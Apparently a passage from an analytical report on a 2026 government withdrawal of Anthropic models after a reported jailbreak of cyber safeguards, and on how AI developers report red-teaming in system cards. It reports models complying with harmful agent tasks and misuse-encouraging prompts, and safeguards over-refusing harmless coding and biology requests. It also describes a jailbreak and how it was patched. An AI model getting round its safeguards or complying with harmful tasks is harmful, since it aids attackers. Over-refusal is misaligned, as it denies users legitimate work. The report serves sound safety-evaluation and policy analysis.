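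The Amazon report probably triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

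This dispute also helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which never had those safeguards and was available only to vetted partners.

### The government's case

The government had good reason to take a jailbreak of Fable 5 more seriously than a jailbreak of most other models. Anthropic had said for months that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using its dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if the safeguards were easy to break, Fable 5 might pose foreseeable risks large enough to justify intervention if it were any other technology.

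Officials also couldn't know on June 12 that the jailbreak would stay narrow. Amazon had found a way around a refusal within days, and UK AISI had already got several steps into longer attacks. If the same approach had worked on harder targets, each extra day online would have given attackers more time to find unknown flaws in other people's software. A temporary withdrawal disrupts some of users' work, but it reduces the risk that someone steals an exploit, which can't be taken back.

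Sacks presented the order as reluctant. He argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and so couldn't reasonably call a bypass of its guardrails minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

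The government's later tests partly support this view. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. If so, the company was too confident that it had solved the problem.

Suspected Chinese access is the weakest of the reported grounds. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos or used the jailbreak, but nobody has published evidence for this. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

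### The case against the order

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for withdrawing a model. It believes that every current model has narrow jailbreaks, and that hardly any company could release anything if one of them were enough to withdraw a model. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The order did not include specific details of the threat.

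Moussouris went further and argued that Amazon's finding wasn't a bypass. Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. She also argued that attackers would use foreign or downloadable models, which US export controls can't reach.

Her account deserves weight because she had read the report and has long experience with export controls. She worked on an international agreement whose first wording had accidentally restricted defensive security work, and she serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and as far as she knew, no other outside expert had read the report.

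The open letter that Moussouris and other security professionals signed is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't seen Amazon's findings. Nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers were better placed to judge the harm of losing the model. They were also right that other models could find and exploit flaws, although the system card's Firefox results suggest that the letter understated Mythos 5's lead.

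Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real reason. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. The dispute makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove that officials invented their concern, especially as the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors.

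### The retests on weaker models

After the withdrawal, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

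This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but much weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which many models can find, so their test could not show whether the technique would also unlock the skills that only Mythos 5 has. Finding out would require testing it on flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such skills, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder targets.

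CAISI may have run one. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios, however, said CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but the first repair for this one technique was poor. CAISI's own report would settle this, but the public has only these second-hand descriptions.

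The final repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The block rate is essentially a measure of whether a known flaw has been fixed, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would handle a different approach.

The drawback is more interruptions to harmless coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had warned about this, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong if the 99 percent figure is right, but she was right about the interruptions.

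The classifier's benefit is harder to see, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find every flaw in Amazon's report. An attacker looking for flaws like these loses only a little convenience. The classifier helps only when Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 misses, and Amazon's report includes no tests of such cases.

### Testing, grading or communication?

Testing was only a small part of the problem. The results published on June 9 did not rule out a narrow jailbreak, so the Amazon report didn't contradict them. But the testers had mostly worked on plainly offensive tasks such as ransomware, while Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards with an ordinary programming request. Before the launch, one outside tester, ALICE, had noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic could have followed this up and published examples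 of the minor jailbreaks it expected, so that officials had something to compare the Amazon report with.

The larger failure was in grading the jailbreak. Anthropic judged it by the very little it had produced, while the government seems to have judged it by what a person might obtain after getting past the safeguards, which could have been a great deal. Both approaches are reasonable, but the two sides had no agreed way to combine them, and Anthropic published its draft severity scale only after the models had returned. Based on the retests, the Amazon finding would probably score zero on that scale, but a government that wanted to know about harder targets would have had good reason to reject that score.

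Poor communication turned this disagreement into a shutdown. A 90-minute deadline left no time to test anything, and Anthropic couldn't respond properly to a threat that nobody had described to it. Anthropic had also spent months warning about Mythos, then seemed to dismiss a report about it. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that Anthropic may have inflamed tensions by hiring Moussouris as its reviewer, because officials saw her as a political opponent.

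Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI could have answered the most important question with much less disruption by running the technique on progressively harder targets during a pause of a few days. Nobody had agreed in advance who could call for such a pause or what result would end it.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test each model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic staff before a broad release. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its fixes so that officials can test them independently.

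Anthropic said on June 12 that the US government had already helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and hadn't objected. Early access therefore won't prevent another dispute unless officials also say before the launch which findings would make them object.

For other researchers, Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme mentioned earlier and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures would have been useful in June, but they would not have stopped Amazon from calling the White House, because Amazon had already reported the jailbreak to Anthropic.

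The government kept its power to intervene. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls says the department may reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

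On June 26, the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The legal basis is also unsettled. The order was a letter telling one company that it needed a licence, and Kessler said such a letter didn't require the review by other departments that licence applications get. Harvard Law Review points out that it is unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from a foreigner.

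At launch, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It planned to give a few life scientists access without the biology safeguards, and to narrow those safeguards for everyone else as soon as it could. It has since announced improvements to them. They need to become more precise as well as stronger, because a classifier that blocks nearly all of biology is hard to jailbreak but makes the model useless to biologists.

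Anthropic's system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that they match or exceed Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Cyber safeguards that were good enough for Fable 5 may not be good enough for its successors, since a jailbreak of the same breadth would give an attacker more cyber capability.

Successive models may face different attacks and judges when each is tested for its own system card. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the study with 7,826 harmful requests mentioned earlier, used the same attacks and judges for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A panel of five AI models checked every apparent success, and the researchers counted it only if at least four agreed. Anthropic could similarly rerun the Amazon technique on each new model, using both the original flaws and flaws that only its newest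 model can find.

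## What published reports reveal and leave out

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reported how much effort each group of testers had made, so outsiders could debate whether it was enough. Readers of other system cards often can't, because the cards omit the amount of effort, the number of failures or the exact model version that external testers examined. Companies have good reasons to keep some details of misuse testing secret, but they leave out much more than those reasons justify.

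### The same questions for three companies

Three cards from 2026 show how much reports differ. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April. Anthropic published a card in June for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. OpenAI published one in September for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates its two models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, the same ratings as GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

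| Question | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios? | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, malicious use of agents | Three cyber disasters, and three biological scenarios with the details withheld | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation |
| Which testers? | Mostly Anthropic, with no expert red-teaming for chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI, SecureBio and four unnamed private organisations | xAI and unnamed outside evaluators |
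| How much effort? | Automated tests only for biology | About 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search, but no hours for the four organisations | "Several thousand" forbidden requests, but no hours or attempts for the outsiders |
| Which version? | Several snapshots for biology, including one without safeguards | The model with its safeguards for red-teaming, and the bare model for jailbreak scores | The final model for xAI's own scores, and an early snapshot for the outsiders |
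| What did they find? | Limited help for people who couldn't already make such weapons | No qualifying jailbreaks by the four organisations, but OpenAI found some that gave help with exploits | Harmful answers to 0–2% of chat requests and 30% of harmful agent tasks |
| What did the company fix? | No red-teaming findings to fix in biology | The jailbreaks that OpenAI found, with testing of the fixes still under way | No list of fixes |
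| What remained at release? | A catastrophic chemical and biological risk that Anthropic calls low but not negligible | Answers to 17.1% of the biology requests that SecureBio wanted refused | The failures on agent tasks, with real-time monitoring still only an idea |

The first column contains little red-teaming because Anthropic did little for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it skipped expert sessions, uplift trials and dedicated chemical red-teaming because Sonnet 5 isn't more capable than models it had already examined. That is a good argument about capability, since experts who found that a stronger model gives only limited help would probably find the same for a weaker one. It is less convincing for safeguards, which can fail in new ways on a new model, although Anthropic also relies on classifiers and a bug bounty. In cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests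 in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Four organisations and no qualifying jailbreak

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the most reassuring result in the card, but also one of the hardest to interpret. The testers had better access than an ordinary attacker because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

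OpenAI outlines the criteria. A jailbreak first has to unlock behaviour that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI then checks how much worse the model performs with the jailbreak than without it. For cybersecurity, it does this with a benchmark for writing exploits. These criteria are a sensible way to ignore trivial bypasses. But the card leaves out the cutoff, the number of jailbreaks that fell below it and how long the four organisations spent looking, which could have been one day each or three months each.

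OpenAI's own search found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which makes weaknesses easier to find. The card reports that OpenAI was still testing the fixes against new attacks, but it doesn't give the number or severity of the jailbreaks.

People outside OpenAI cannot tell from its published computing figures whether its automated search for Astra was harder or less hard than the one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for Astra, the more dangerous model. But the Astra figure covers only one part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient.

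The card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't mention the UK AI Security Institute, which had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The institute does appear elsewhere in the card, where it tests how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning and notes that it had limited time. OpenAI could easily clarify whether the institute also tested the safeguards. It may not have, or OpenAI may have left out the result.

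SecureBio's results are more informative, because they include a failure rate and the cost to legitimate users.

| SecureBio's test of biology safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards stop more harmful requests but also block almost five times as many harmless ones. The 17.1 percent of harmful requests that still get through doesn't necessarily measure how often the model gives dangerous answers. SecureBio pointed out in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers that get through vary widely in risk.

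### Zeros and an early snapshot

xAI's card is eight pages long and contains some surprisingly unflattering numbers. On AgentHarm, the set of harmful tasks for agents described earlier, Grok 4.20 went along with 30 percent of the tasks, and nobody had used a jailbreak. xAI's response was that it would keep exploring further measures, such as real-time monitoring.

The chat results look far better. Grok 4.20's rate of harmful answers was 0.00 both for plain requests and with jailbreaks in the system prompt. With jailbreaks in the user's message, the rate was 0.01 for the ordinary version and 0.02 for the version in which several agents work together.

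Another test in the same card makes that last weakness look much worse. In an automated audit that xAI reports under loss of control, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of cases when system prompts encouraged misuse, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model becoming better at following system prompts. The two tests use different scenarios, so both results can be correct. But the 32 percent figure isn't in the section on malicious use, so someone who reads only that section will see just the zero.

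xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version for red-teaming, with a focus on catastrophic risks. The card doesn't name them or report what they found. Even if they found nothing, they found nothing in a model that differed from the one people can use.

xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because its hacking skills don't exceed those of the best existing models. Like the baseline in Anthropic's draft severity scale, this one moves as models improve, so it can hide a general rise in the help available to attackers.

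Chinese developers have also published some misuse testing. DeepSeek included jailbreak tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a model that anyone could download. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and acknowledged that jailbreaks could make it produce dangerous content.

Scores from outside testers make up for some of the differences between cards. For example, Gray Swan tested both GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so readers can compare the two without relying on either company's account. These scores can't replace a card, because Gray Swan doesn't know what each company found before release or what it left unfixed.

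### One exact count in nine reports

Kaur checked nine reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025 for how many trials each test result was based on and how many of them failed. Across all nine, only one result on a yes-or-no measure of harm included both exact numbers. None of the reports included how strongly the results of related requests depended on one another, which readers need to know to judge how much evidence a test provides.

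Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates all the cards in the table above. The one exact result is presumably from the Claude 2 test mentioned earlier, in which four of 328 harmful requests produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. That suggests a failure rate of 1.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 3.09 percent).

The 1.2 percent is the share of requests that went wrong. Anthropic took five answers to each request but didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't tell how often a user making these requests would get a harmful one.

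According to its card, about half of the answers to one of the four requests were bad, which means two or three out of five. If a single bad answer was enough to flag a request, each of the other three requests had between one and five bad answers, and the total is between 5 and 18.

| What the rate measures | Failures | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one harmful answer | 4 | 328 | 1.2% |
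| Harmful answers, lowest possible number | 5 | 1,640 | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers, highest possible number | 18 | 1,640 | 1.1% |

A million such requests, each sent once, would produce between about 3,000 and 11,000 harmful answers. The rate per request better predicts what happens when someone sends the same request five times. Both rates are legitimate, and a company could quote whichever suits its argument. Anthropic scored all 1,640 answers, so it could have prevented the confusion by publishing one more number.

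Newer cards are somewhat better at reporting counts and uncertainty. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports that the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions. OpenAI's card for Astra gives exact counts for some tests of skill, such as the 86 of 226 hacking challenges that the model solved for Irregular. It gives jailbreak scores as percentages with confidence intervals. For example, the model on its own withstood 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cyber attacks (interval 88.4 to 94.4 percent).

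An interval is much better than a bare percentage, partly because readers can use it to estimate the missing number of trials:

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ h²

Here p is the score and h is half the width of the interval. GPT-5.5 scored 57.0 percent on the same cyber attacks, with an interval from 51.9 to 62.1, so p is 0.57 and h is 0.051. The formula therefore gives about 360 attacks. This estimate assumes that the attacks were independent, but they came from attacker models, which tend to produce similar attacks, so the set may contain less evidence than its size suggests.

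### A form for reporting a clean result

To prevent such gaps, Kaur proposes a 22-field form that a company would fill in for each model and each kind of harm before relying on a test that found nothing. A real result, such as Grok 4.20's score of 0.00 on plain chat requests, helps explain some of the most important fields.

| Field | What xAI's card provides |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Violations of xAI's safety policy, with no breakdown |
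| Method | A fixed list of single messages in six languages |
| Number of requests | "Several thousand" |
| Number of harmful answers | Not given |
| Answers per request | Not given |
| How closely results for related requests agree | Not given |
| How often the same test catches a model known to be unsafe | Not given |
| Strongest claim the result supports | Fewer than 0.5% of these requests got a harmful answer |

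The last row follows from rounding. If the list had 3,000 requests, a rate of 0.00 could mean anywhere from 0 to 14 harmful answers. If there were none, xAI could claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate on similar requests was below 0.1 percent. If there were 14, the observed rate alone would be almost five times that. Reporting a third decimal place would have helped, but reporting the counts of harmful answers and requests would have been better.

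Other fields on the form record whether a model also resists rewordings and kinds of attack that its developers had held back. OpenAI already has some of this information for Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, but the card gives a single score for both halves, so readers can't tell whether Astra did much worse on the unfamiliar half.

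Kaur's claim that companies already hold everything the form asks for is too optimistic. The counts are in their records, but some other fields, such as the test's success rates on safe and unsafe models and its resemblance to real attacks, would take extra work to measure.

The form also has no fields for the testers' hours, skill or budget, so it suits a fixed list of requests better than a campaign by experts, where those facts matter most. A combined version could keep Kaur's counts and add the testers' effort and access, the active safeguards, and the number of findings still unresolved at release.

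### What companies have good reason to keep secret

The best reason to leave details out of a published report is that some would help attackers. OpenAI reasonably withholds its biological scenarios, each pairing a pathogen with a type of attacker, because they could serve as a guide. It shared them with selected outsiders for comment. It also withholds the names of products in which Astra found previously unknown flaws, since the makers may not have fixed them yet. More details went into an internal report that OpenAI's leadership used when approving the launch.

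Contracts are a weaker excuse for leaving out details. Agreements like OpenAI's can stop a tester from publishing without approval, but the company wrote them and can give that approval. A confidentiality clause also doesn't explain why the developer's own card leaves out how many hours the tester worked, since it only restricts the tester.

Competition is a stronger reason to withhold details. A detailed account of a safeguard can help rivals copy it, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment of its research. A company that reports 40 jailbreaks can also look worse than one that barely searched and reports none. This discourages honest reporting, but it doesn't show that the figures are dangerous to publish, and it is an argument for making every company publish the same ones.

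| Detail | Harm from publishing it | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts and attack steps | Attackers can copy them | Keep secret |
| Detailed biological scenarios | They could help someone plan an attack | Share with vetted experts |
| Activity that triggers a ban | Attackers can stay just below it | Keep secret |
| Topics on which a safeguard is weak | Attackers learn where to try first | Publish after the fix |
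| Hours, attempts, and testers' skill and access | Very little | Publish |
| Model version and active safeguards | Very little, if described in general terms | Publish |
| Numbers of trials and failures | Very little for broad areas | Publish |
| Findings by severity, fixed and still open | Some, because it confirms that weaknesses exist | Publish totals |

The time a jailbreak took is the hardest of the "publish" items to defend, because a criminal who reads that experts needed six hours learns that an attempt is practical. But OpenAI published that figure for GPT-5.5, and criminals already assume that jailbreaks exist. Defenders gain more from the figure, because a bank or hospital that knows safeguards can be broken in hours can prepare for it.

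Similarly, stating in a card that "two severe cyber jailbreaks remain unfixed" might attract people to look for them. The company could report a combined total for all areas, or wait a fixed period, such as 30 days, before publishing the finding. OpenAI already keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the Astra card and has used it to correct a wrongly configured health test. It could also use the list to record when fixes for its own jailbreaks passed a retest.

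The names of testing organisations are another borderline item. Naming them lets readers check their experience and their financial ties to the company, but it also tells thieves which organisations may have access to unprotected models. Attackers had already probed METR's systems in May. Companies could describe an organisation's experience and ties without naming it. The Astra card partly does this. It says that the four organisations are experienced and have worked with OpenAI across several launches, but not how much they depend on OpenAI for income. The Grok card describes neither the experience nor the ties of xAI's evaluators.

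### The charge of security theater

Critics have long suspected that red-teaming serves partly to reassure the public. In a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined companies' exercises and the research literature and found little agreement on what red-teaming should cover or how to judge it. They accepted that it can be valuable, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In 2023, the research institute Data & Society argued in a policy brief that red-teaming suits well-defined technical problems, and that companies also need audits, assessments of their products' effects and other forms of accountability.

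Developers reply that their tests find real weaknesses and lead to real changes, though they don't claim that red-teaming is conclusive. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says that some universal ones probably exist for any such model. It uses several layers of safeguards, keeps attacking the model after launch and has a team to respond to new findings. Kaur partly sides with the developers, arguing that dismissing safety tests as worthless is an overcorrection because even a modest test can provide good evidence about common failures.

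Developers have the better case when they argue that red-teaming is more than theater. It found jailbreaks that OpenAI fixed before releasing Astra, and it led Anthropic to pause the general release of new frontier models over weak classifiers. The 2026 cards also include unflattering results, such as Grok's 30 percent on harmful agent tasks.

The criticism applies much more strongly to how companies report the tests. "Four organisations found no qualifying jailbreak" reassures readers without giving them anything to check. xAI's statement that outsiders had tested an early version likewise omits the results. Readers can't tell from either statement whether the testing was excellent or a few hours of poor work.

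Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to say that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It could add a similar warning, along with the hours and the cutoff, to the paragraph about the four organisations.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*, and gave none of them more than a C+ in 2025. The institute also organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and in 2025 it backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. An organisation that wants AI development to slow down may well grade strictly, so the letter grades should be read with some caution.

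The index's factual findings depend less on its views. In summer 2025, it found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. That count is out of date, since the Grok 4.20 card reports tests of both. The card also shows that counting the companies that report tests has limits, because a card can cover every expected topic and still leave out the numbers needed to judge the results.

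One of Kaur's proposed reforms would answer the charge of theater more directly than longer cards would. Before testing, companies would publish the harms they plan to test for, the failure rate they want to detect and the result that would change their decision. This would prevent them from dismissing a test as unimportant after a bad result. Medicine adopted similar rules for drug trials after early trials had missed serious side effects.

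OpenAI's public card says leadership found Astra's safeguards sufficient, but doesn't say what result would have been insufficient. Anthropic disclosed more about Fable 5, publishing both the standard for its classifiers and UK AISI's unfinished test of them, so outsiders could see the gap between the two and criticise the decision to release the model.
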